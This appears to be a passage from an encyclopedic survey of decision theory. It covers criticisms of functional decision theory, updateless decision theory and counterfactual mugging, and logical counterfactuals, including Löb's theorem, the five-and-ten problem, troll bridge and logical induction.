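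Demski answers that every theory which picks the best option has such points. A small change in the probability that one event causes another can also reverse CDT's advice. But when a probability changes gradually, the two options become equal in value before the advice switches, so little is at stake at that point. If subjunctive dependence were all or nothing, one-boxing would jump from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to hundreds of thousands of dollars better. FDT can avoid this jump if dependence comes in degrees, like the credence s in the case of the similar twins. The two options would then be equally good at s = 0.001, and one-boxing would be better above that. Nobody has yet explained how to measure s for an onlooker who only partly understands.

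### Better rewards and rational acts

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone whose secret would ruin her if it came out. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting her, though not infallible, demands a single payment of $1. She is certain she will never face anything similar again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane because she has already received the demand, so not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

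He grants that being the kind of person who refuses can be beneficial, but denies that this makes refusing rational. How well a theory does also depends on which people are compared. Among those who have received the demand, followers of CDT lose $1 and followers of FDT are ruined. FDT does better only if the comparison includes people who never received a demand because the blackmailer expected them to refuse. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would care about those people too, but even she would avoid FDT in a world where somebody punished its followers.

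Yudkowsky and Soares set such punishments aside as unfair. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how she reaches her decision. They say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. A causal decision theorist can object that Newcomb's problem isn't fair on her understanding of "depends", because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. For instance, a game could punish anyone who acts as a particular functional decision theorist would. Its outcome would depend only on behaviour, but she would always lose.

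Schwarz also offers a case in which he thinks FDT does worse without any such punishment. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output had been "no children", the man might never have been born.

Suppose that not existing has utility 0, a miserable life with children 60 and a childless life 100. Suppose also that the man thinks he would have had an even chance of not existing if his decision procedure's output had been "no children". Under FDT, having children is worth 60 and not having them is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so FDT recommends having children even though he already exists. CDT recommends not having them, which gives him 100.

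A reader replied under the post that FDT makes it more likely that such people exist at all. Schwarz answered that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. In his example, the man who does best is a causal decision theorist whose father follows FDT, so he gains from a policy that he doesn't follow himself. If his father had followed CDT too, he would probably not have been born. The comparison therefore depends on whether to count people who never exist, which the definition of fairness doesn't settle.

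Schwarz thinks a simpler way to design agents who cooperate and resist blackmail is to change what they care about. If each twin in the prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's winnings as its own, then cooperating is better whatever the other does. The twins' combined winnings are $2,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 if the other cooperates, and $1,001,000 instead of $2,000 if the other defects. Similarly, under CDT, a proud victim who would rather be ruined than give in has reason to refuse a blackmailer. This may be good advice for a designer, but it leaves open what an agent should do if it cares only about its own winnings.

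MacAskill argues that we should judge acts and character separately. Under CDT, defecting can be the right act even if it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates. Demski replies that FDT recommends its own use in many problems where CDT and EDT would recommend switching to FDT. This is an advantage only if the correct theory must recommend its own use, which the critics deny.

### Causal graphs with mechanisms

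MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, set out a framework that makes it easier to see where the theories part ways. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision D, the prediction and the utility U. A mechanised graph adds a variable for the mechanism behind each of these, which fixes how probable its values are given the other variables that feed into it. The mechanism behind D is the agent's decision rule, written R here. An arrow runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor responds to the agent's rule. The theories then maximise different quantities:

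EDT: E(U | D = d, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observations)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r)).

In EDT, the decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the decision, cutting its link to the rule, while FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

The twin prisoner's dilemma also requires choosing how to interpret a change in R. It can be a change in how the program's code runs on one machine, which leaves the twin the same, or a change in how that code runs everywhere, which changes the twin too. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of model physical and the second logical. FDT uses a logical model.

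FDT therefore combines two ideas that people could accept separately. It uses logical rather than physical causes, and it doesn't condition on what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call theories that condition on observations "updateful" and theories that don't "updateless". Either kind can use evidential, causal or logical links, which gives six theories.

| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
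|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The twin argument supports only using logical links, and the bomb argument counts only against ignoring observations. Someone who accepts both could adopt updateful FDT, cooperate with her twin and take the right-hand box. But she would not pay the driver once she was in the city, so the driver would probably not take her there.

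The framework also shows what each theory requires an agent to know. She can learn what EDT requires by watching similar agents and recording what they did and how they fared. She can in principle learn what CDT requires by running a randomised trial that assigns acts in a way no predictor could foresee. FDT requires her to know what depends on the output of a procedure wherever it runs, and nobody has described an experiment that would reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only correlations, is probably an adequate substitute.

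### What the two main papers define

FDT has two main papers. The one by Yudkowsky and Soares gives the formula and works through examples. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, compares in fairly general terms how the three theories perform. It grew out of material cut from early drafts of the other paper, according to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both worked.

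The formula is exact given the agent's credences and the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph for each problem by hand. Working out how an agent could learn these graphs is, in their view, perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They also leave open what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

They say that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, she also supposes that she performs it. In the blackmail case, supposing that FDT outputs "refuse" usually means supposing that no demand arrives, so she has nothing to refuse.

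Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a slightly different version of their formula, in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a response to what she has just observed. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

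## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy before learning

Updateless decision theory (UDT) generalizes the reasoning that leads Parfit's hitchhiker to pay her driver once she is safe. An updateless agent keeps her prior, the credences she had before she observed anything, and uses it to find the best policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything she might observe. She then performs the act that the policy assigns to what she has observed.

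### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor you know to be honest tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You will never meet the predictor again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

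Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just loses $100. The predictor doesn't have to be infallible. If it is right with probability r about what you would do after tails, paying is worth r × $5,000 − $50 and refusing (1 − r) × $5,000, so paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505.

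According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads, and it isn't evidence that it did, since you already know it landed tails. The hitchhiker is alive because she is someone who pays, but the person who pays here gets nothing for it. Nesov makes the case harder for readers who believe in parallel universes by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so hardly anyone gets the $10,000.

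One reader of the post suggested a more familiar version. A company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. When the sellers reach your house, only two tickets are left, and none of the others has won. You are out, so a friend buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other readers replied that you also have a friendship to protect, and that he might do you a similar favour again. The prize also didn't depend on your willingness to repay him.

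### Two versions of the theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) appeared five months after Nesov's post. It describes a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. S has a list of programs that the universe might be running, some of which contain S, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. It chooses as follows:

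1. It supposes that S returns a particular output when given X.
2. It estimates how probable each possible history of the listed programs is on that supposition.
3. It averages the utilities of the histories, weighted by these probabilities.
4. It repeats this for every other output and returns the one with the highest average.

The supposition makes a difference wherever one of the programs runs S on X or runs something that must give a matching output. Dai left the estimates in step 2 to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", because assigning probabilities to mathematical claims was an open problem.

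S never rules out a program because of what X contains. Dai works through counterfactual mugging with an agent that starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 either way. It therefore pays, even though X includes the information that the coin landed tails.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Updating by Bayes' theorem gives the same numbers. The two methods give different answers when an act assigned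 to one observation affects the payoff in cases where the agent observes something else, as when a predictor's payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

Dai's first algorithm, known as UDT1, chooses its output for one input at a time, which can prevent copies from coordinating. Suppose someone copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Without communicating, each picks option A or option B. They get $20 between them if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer A to B unless its mathematical intuition happens to link its choice of A with copy 2's choice of B. If it breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, copy 2 will do the same and they will get nothing.

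Dai's solution, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), was to choose the whole policy at once. There are four policies in this example. Two of them assign the same option to both numbers and are worth nothing, and two assign different options and are worth $20. Both copies run the same search and break the tie between the two good policies in the same way, so each can do its own part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the general formula for this version, UDT1.1. If f is a policy, E a possible history and M(f, E) the probability of that history given the policy, then

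EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value before it looks at its input, and then returns f*(X).

### Transparent boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor rewards people who would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full, can also be treated as a choice of policy. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the policy of leaving the thousand when the million is there, and otherwise taking both boxes, is worth

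0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Taking both boxes whatever she sees is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. UDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 she can see. CDT and EDT recommend taking it, because she already knows what the boxes contain. Schwarz considers taking both boxes rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although he grants that most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

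The best policy depends on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose she puts in the million only if she expects the chooser to take just the large box even on seeing it empty. The best policy is then always to take just the large box. This policy earns $990,000 on average, but one in a hundred people who follow it will find the large box empty and leave with nothing, although they could have taken $1,000. A reader of cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) suggested that an updateless agent would take just the large box even when it is empty, for the same reason that it pays the mugger.

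### Promises, policies and copies

An updateless agent behaves as if she had made a promise, even if she never made one. A causal decision theorist who heard about the mugging before the toss could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. After tails, paying would then be cheaper than refusing, so CDT would recommend it. But this plan requires advance warning and someone to enforce the contract. In Nesov's story the agent has neither, because she learns of the scheme and the result of the toss at the same time.

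A causal or evidential theorist who refuses to pay the mugger need not be inconsistent, either. Some philosophers recommend "sophisticated" choice, in which an agent predicts what she will later choose and makes only plans she will carry out. A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) pointed out that such an agent abandons no plan when she refuses, since she never planned to pay. Wei Dai replied that if she could rewrite herself before the coin toss, she would still turn herself into an agent who pays. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends the same acts as the updateless theories but explains them as cooperation with one's past self. On that account, someone could pay the mugger and still accept the standard theory of rational choice.

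Updatelessness is also separate from FDT's treatment of copies, as the classification by MacDermott and colleagues shows. Someone could cooperate with her twin, who has the same information, and still refuse to pay the mugger because she knows the coin landed tails. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it is also updateless, so it recommends paying the mugger. The version they prefer, which chooses a whole policy, is close to UDT1.1.

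### The case for ignoring what you have learned

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT would refuse to pay the mugger but, if asked beforehand, would see the value of agreeing to pay. An updateless agent has no reason to bind or rewrite herself, because she already follows the policy that is best by her prior. The entry describes this as important for AI systems that might rewrite their own code, since self-modification is risky.

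This advantage follows almost directly from the definition of UDT, because a theory's followers will do well by whatever standard it maximises. If you think a choice should take account of everything the agent knows, you can accept that paying is the better policy when judged by the prior and still deny that the prior is the right standard once the coin has landed.

A symmetrical version of the mugging seems to give a better argument. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Unlike in the original, someone who would pay in both cases gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while someone who would refuse in both gains nothing. But an agent who updates can pay here too, if she is confident that she would make the same choice after the other result, because paying is then evidence that she will receive $10,000.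 The argument therefore supports taking correlations into account at least as much as it supports ignoring observations.

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) traces the theory to the views that there is no objective present moment or persisting self, that every outcome of a chance event happens in some parallel universe, and that a perfect model of you is no different in principle from you. If these views are true, counterfactual mugging is equivalent to a game in which you make the same choice in two equally real places. Paying $100 in one to collect $10,000 in the other would then be clearly worthwhile. But the views are controversial, and Nesov's stipulation about parallel universes removes much of their force in his own example.

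### Which prior, and from when?

The main objection is that the prior gives half its weight to an outcome the agent now knows did not happen, so the $4,950 is the expected value of a gamble that is already over. Some of Nesov's readers tested their confidence in the theory by raising the stakes. In their version, the predictor would have revealed how to build a safe and beneficial artificial intelligence after heads, but after tails it asks you to murder fifteen people. One reader was willing to do it. Another said that in such a situation it would be more likely that you had gone insane, and a third called this a dodge.

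The agent also needs to know which prior to use, because her answer can depend on it. If her prior credence in heads is h, paying is the better policy when

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100,

that is, when h is above about 0.0099. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the usual figure of 0.5 comes from. You had no opinion about this coin until the predictor told you it was fair, and by then it had also told you how the coin landed. To get 0.5, you have to accept that the coin was fair while setting aside that it landed tails. UDT by itself doesn't explain why you should take account of one piece of news and not the other.

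A related difficulty is deciding when to fix the prior. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting the mugger. Paying the mugger is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is the better policy if p is above about 0.33. Meeting the mugger would make p irrelevant if you could update on it, but it is hard to see why you may use that observation and not the observation that the coin landed tails. Another reader argued that an opposite predictor, who rewards people who would pay, is about as probable as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. That estimate may be reasonable, but someone with a different prior could reject it.

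In the discussion under Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, one researcher argued that the prior is inevitably subjective. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe that the prior makes probable, and no prior is best in every kind of universe. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

### A digit of pi

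Suppose the predictor uses a digit of pi in place of the coin. It picks a digit at random, say the trillionth after the decimal point, and works out whether it is even or odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid $100 had it been odd. The predictor tells you that the digit is odd and asks for the $100.

Before doing any calculation, you might reasonably have given each answer a credence of 0.5, in which case the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950. But unlike the result of a coin flip, the trillionth digit of pi could not have been different. To pay on updateless grounds, you need a prior that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a mathematical falsehood.

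That prior must therefore leave some mathematical facts uncertain, such as some of the digits of pi. It can't leave all of them uncertain, because the agent needs basic facts like 2 + 2 = 4 to work out which policy is best. There is no agreed way to decide which facts to leave uncertain, and UDT1.1 doesn't specify one. It has the agent choose a policy without using its observations, but lets the mathematical intuition use anything it works out.

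A similar problem arises in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can reason that such an agent will simulate her, learn what she predicted and then take both boxes, whatever the prediction was. She therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The agent would have done better if the predictor could have been sure that it would not use the result of its simulation. cousin_it included the problem in a list of open problems, and Dai, replying to the list thirteen years later, considered it still unsolved.

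One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which agents update on the results of their calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent pays when the mugger uses a coin and refuses when the mugger uses a digit of pi. The reader accepted that this gives up some expected value, but saw no reason to expect muggings with digits of pi to be common. Soto answered that there is no sharp line between mathematical and empirical information, and that other agents may not follow the same rule and could gain from breaking it.

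### Dai's doubts and Soto's argument

Dai wrote that in its early days UDT looked like a clear advance, because it seemed to solve several problems at once. In the later post he is no longer sure that it is even on the right track, and lists seven problems that nobody, as far as he knows, has definitively solved:

- People seem to care specially about themselves, here and now, but UDT assumes that an agent's values don't depend on who or when it is.
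- Nobody knows how to make an agent updateless about mathematics, or how to stop such agents from racing to commit themselves before they have thought.
- UDT treats rival views about what to infer from one's own existence as differences in preference. This may be a mistake, and if it isn't, those preferences need a source.
- A few causal decision theorists in a population of updateless agents can do better than everyone else.
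- Game theory is more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.
- It is unclear how to define what would follow if a computation had a different output.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 illustrate the fourth problem. Suppose that 90% of a large population are updateless and 10% follow CDT, and that people meet at random without knowing which kind they face. If the updateless agents all cooperate, each expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If they all defected, each would get only 1, so cooperating is their best policy. But a causal decision theorist defects and expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. She doesn't want to become updateless, although the case for UDT relied on the claim that followers of CDT would want to change. One reply is that she profits as an unsuspected cheat does, because others wrongly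 think her choice matches theirs. This explains her success, but it also means that whether an agent should want to become updateless depends on the other agents in the population.

Soto argues that an agent who responds to new information can adapt to situations her prior didn't anticipate, but that a rival who can foresee her response may exploit her. Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are therefore afraid to learn. He said they can take in any information and then respond as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that it is hard to decide which information an act should depend on. The agent has to decide this by her prior, before she has thought much about the situation. She may be stuck with a policy that only looked good because her prior left something out, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Soto thinks updateless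 agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments for these reasons, and he sees no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would converge on compatible policies. Neither he nor Yudkowsky tested their claims on actual agents.

### How the theories compare

The table below gives each theory's usual verdict. The verdicts for Newcomb's problem apply when the predictor models the chooser's reasoning. "Disputed" means supporters or critics of the theory disagree about what it recommends.

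In the smoking lesion problem, AlephNeil thinks that UDT recommends smoking, because the agent is choosing what her decision procedure should be and can disregard any influence the lesion had on it. One reader praised the rest of his account but thought that recasting the problem this way "seems like cheating". In the psychopath button problem, what FDT and UDT recommend depends on whether psychopaths use a different decision procedure from other people, which the problem doesn't specify.

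| | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Two boxes | One box (disputed) | One box | One box |
| **Transparent boxes, million visible** | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| **Smoking lesion** | Smoke | Abstain (disputed) | Smoke | Smoke (disputed) |
| **XOR blackmail** | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Death in Damascus, journey costs a little** | Disputed | Stay | Stay | Stay |
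| **Damascus, unpredictable coin for $1** | Refuse the coin | Buy the coin | Buy the coin | Buy the coin |
| **Psychopath button** | Disputed | Don't press | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Adversarial offer** | Buy a box (disputed) | Buy nothing | Buy nothing | Buy nothing |
| **Twin prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
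| **The bomb** | Right box | Right box | Left box (disputed) | Left box (disputed) |
| **Counterfactual mugging, after tails** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| **The same with a digit of pi** | Refuse | Refuse | Disputed | Disputed |

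## What would follow if a procedure gave a different output

FDT and UDT compare what would follow from different outputs of the agent's decision procedure, but a deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input. If that output is "one box", then "the output is two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like 6288 + 1048 = 7337, and in classical logic any statement follows from a falsehood. For example, subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, which would mean that an empty box contains a million dollars.

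A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had an output that it does not have. Some of these claims seem plainly better than others. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a working calculator would display 7337, but its case would not change color. FDT and UDT need a rule for telling the good claims from the bad ones. Ordinary logic doesn't supply one, because in ordinary logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Conditional probability doesn't supply one either, because the probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't perform the act.

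Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if FDT had a different output. The comparison is reassuring as long as the agent doesn't know what it will do, just as mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. But an agent that can read its own code may be able to work out its choice before making it, and it can then go wrong even when there is no predictor or twin.

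### Löb's theorem

The explanation depends on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. A proof in PA is a string of symbols that a computer can check. Since numbers can encode strings, PA can express the claim that a sentence P has a proof in PA, which logicians write as □P.

Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, so one might expect PA to prove "if □P, then P" for every sentence P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for sentences it can prove anyway:

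If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Such sentences exist for much the same reason that a program can contain a description of itself.

1. Assume that PA proves □P → P.
2. Reasoning within PA, suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, since it is equivalent to L. "L is provable" is also provable, because PA can check the proof of L. Together these make P provable.
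3. By the assumption in step 1, P follows. So PA has proved "if L is provable, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L.
5. PA can check this proof, so it proves "L is provable". Combined with step 3, this proves P.

If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it can prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

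Löb's theorem can help programs that read each other's code to cooperate, but it can also lead a program that reasons about its own code to make a foolish choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that takes the $5. The agent is a program A, and its surroundings are a program U that returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. Each has access to the other's code. A works like this:

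1. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise it returns 10.

This looks safe, since taking the $5 isn't really better. But let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". PA can reason about P as follows:

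1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then A's search will find a proof in which x is greater than y, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5. (Because the search has a time limit, the argument strictly needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, but the result is the same if the search is long enough.)

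Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and P is true, so the agent can't correct the mistake by checking its work or thinking for longer. "If A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true only because A returns 5, and A returns 5 because it has proved that sentence.

The program favours the $5 slightly, since it takes the $10 only by default. A fairer program would look for any proof of what both acts lead to, then take the act with the higher payoff. If it checks short proofs first, it will take the $10, because U is so simple that the proof that gives the correct payoffs is very short. But someone could replace U with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse. The correct proof would then be long, while a spurious proof could still be short because it avoids analysing U in detail.

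Making the agent slightly unsure of its choice often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the path on the left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would probably do other stupid things in that case, so it expects disaster conditional on going right. Its expected utilities are well defined, but they don't show what the path on the right is like. An agent that always goes left because of them makes the same mistake as the agent that takes the $5.

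### Troll bridge

A common defence against spurious proofs is the chicken rule, which makes an agent perform an act at once if it ever proves that it won't. If its logic is consistent, the agent then can't prove in advance which act it will choose, so it can't dismiss an act just because it won't perform it.

Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats this defence. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0.

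In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything its logic proves. If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. If its credence that it won't cross is 0, it stays off the bridge. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can reason as follows:

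1. Suppose it is provable that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. By the first supposition, I was certain that crossing would get me −10, so I can't have crossed because it looked better than wading. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing gets me −10, then crossing does get me −10.

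By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing gets the agent −10. The agent therefore wades, although crossing would have been safe if it had crossed because that looked better. The agent is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, rather than cautious about a small risk. If the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent would be just as certain and would still give up the 10.

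An agent like this would cross only if something had gone wrong with its logic, so it had better not cross. One of Demski's readers thought the reasoning looked sane when put in those plain words. Demski thinks an agent that is still deciding should not reason this way, although an observer who knew the code and saw the agent step onto the bridge could conclude that its logic had gone wrong. A chess player who assumed that she would make a certain move only if she were mad, and would therefore play badly afterwards, might reject a good move only because she wasn't going to make it.

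Demski calls troll bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault would cause both a certain act and harm, and the agent avoids the act because it is a sign of the fault. An agent that adds "I cross" to what it knows and then works out what follows treats its own act as an observation, much as EDT does.

Without the chicken rule, designers again face spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Another proposal is to trust a counterfactual if it has a short proof, on the theory that spurious ones take longer to prove. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this fails, in which an agent chooses between an act that certainly yields 5 and another that yields nothing if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Demski says troll bridge was originally invented as an objection to the same proposal.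 He also considers the possibility that the problem is too hard, and that any agent that reasons about its own logic will be vulnerable to it.

### Uncertainty about logic

Peano arithmetic is either consistent or not, and the agent's code determines its output. But no real agent has time to work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it could assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to mathematical claims, including claims about its own output. It could then condition on each possible output as it would on any other uncertain event.

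Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed the best-known theory of such credences, logical induction. It treats credences as prices in a market for bets on mathematical sentences. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if nobody can find a pattern in certain remote digits of pi, the prices should eventually give even and odd equal probability. This would help with a mugging that depends on a digit of pi.

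But good credences about mathematics don't guarantee good credences about acts the agent hardly ever performs. If the agent never takes the $10, bets on what would happen if it did never pay out, so the market can't correct their price. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that maximising expected utility with these credences fails for reasons of this kind. Adding random choices would solve the problem, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require them. Logical induction also provides little information about what an agent can achieve in a limited time. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), it sets no upper bound on a bounded reasoner's abilities and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

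### Trying every act now and then

An agent that occasionally acts at random can learn from experience what each act brings. It might choose at random in one round out of a hundred and follow its best estimates in the others. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would sometimes take the $10 and find that it was worth $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will choose at random, because it could then treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

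Even then, it learns only what happens when it performs an act unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a one-off theft from random exploration, so the applicant could learn that stealing benefits her. But if she stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in her code and not hire her.

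Newcomb's problem shows the same effect. Suppose the predictor forecasts an agent's usual choice and can't foresee its experiments. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,000,000, and finds that it gets $1,001,000 when it experiments with taking both. If it switches to taking both, it usually gets $1,000, and gets nothing when it experiments with taking one. Either way, its experiments favour taking both boxes. Exploration therefore leads it to CDT's answer and doesn't give it the logical counterfactual that FDT needs, in which the prediction changes with the choice.

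Exploring doesn't get the agent across the troll's bridge, either. The troll treats randomness as a dumb reason to cross and punishes it too, and Demski shows that the argument from Löb's theorem still works. He adds, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with logical induction might cross safely for a long time and then stop permanently once it found the argument. A simpler agent that learned only from rewards would never find that argument. It might keep crossing if it started out optimistic, or explosions during its experiments might deter it.

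### Judging advice by its results

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what an untaken act would have paid. Their agent faces a series of decision problems and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each act it performs. Their theory doesn't assign any reward to the acts it doesn't perform. Before each choice the agent estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward for following the recommendation. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

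- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder's advice, and the bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets every hypothesis bid again eventually.

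Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, with a reward of 1 for taking the $10 bill and 0.5 for taking the $5 bill. The hypothesis "take the $10, and you will get 1" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent must estimate its reward as 1, and since it may not overestimate, it must take the $10 in almost every round. A spurious proof that the $10 is worthless does not change this, because the agent relies on the rewards it received when it took the bill.

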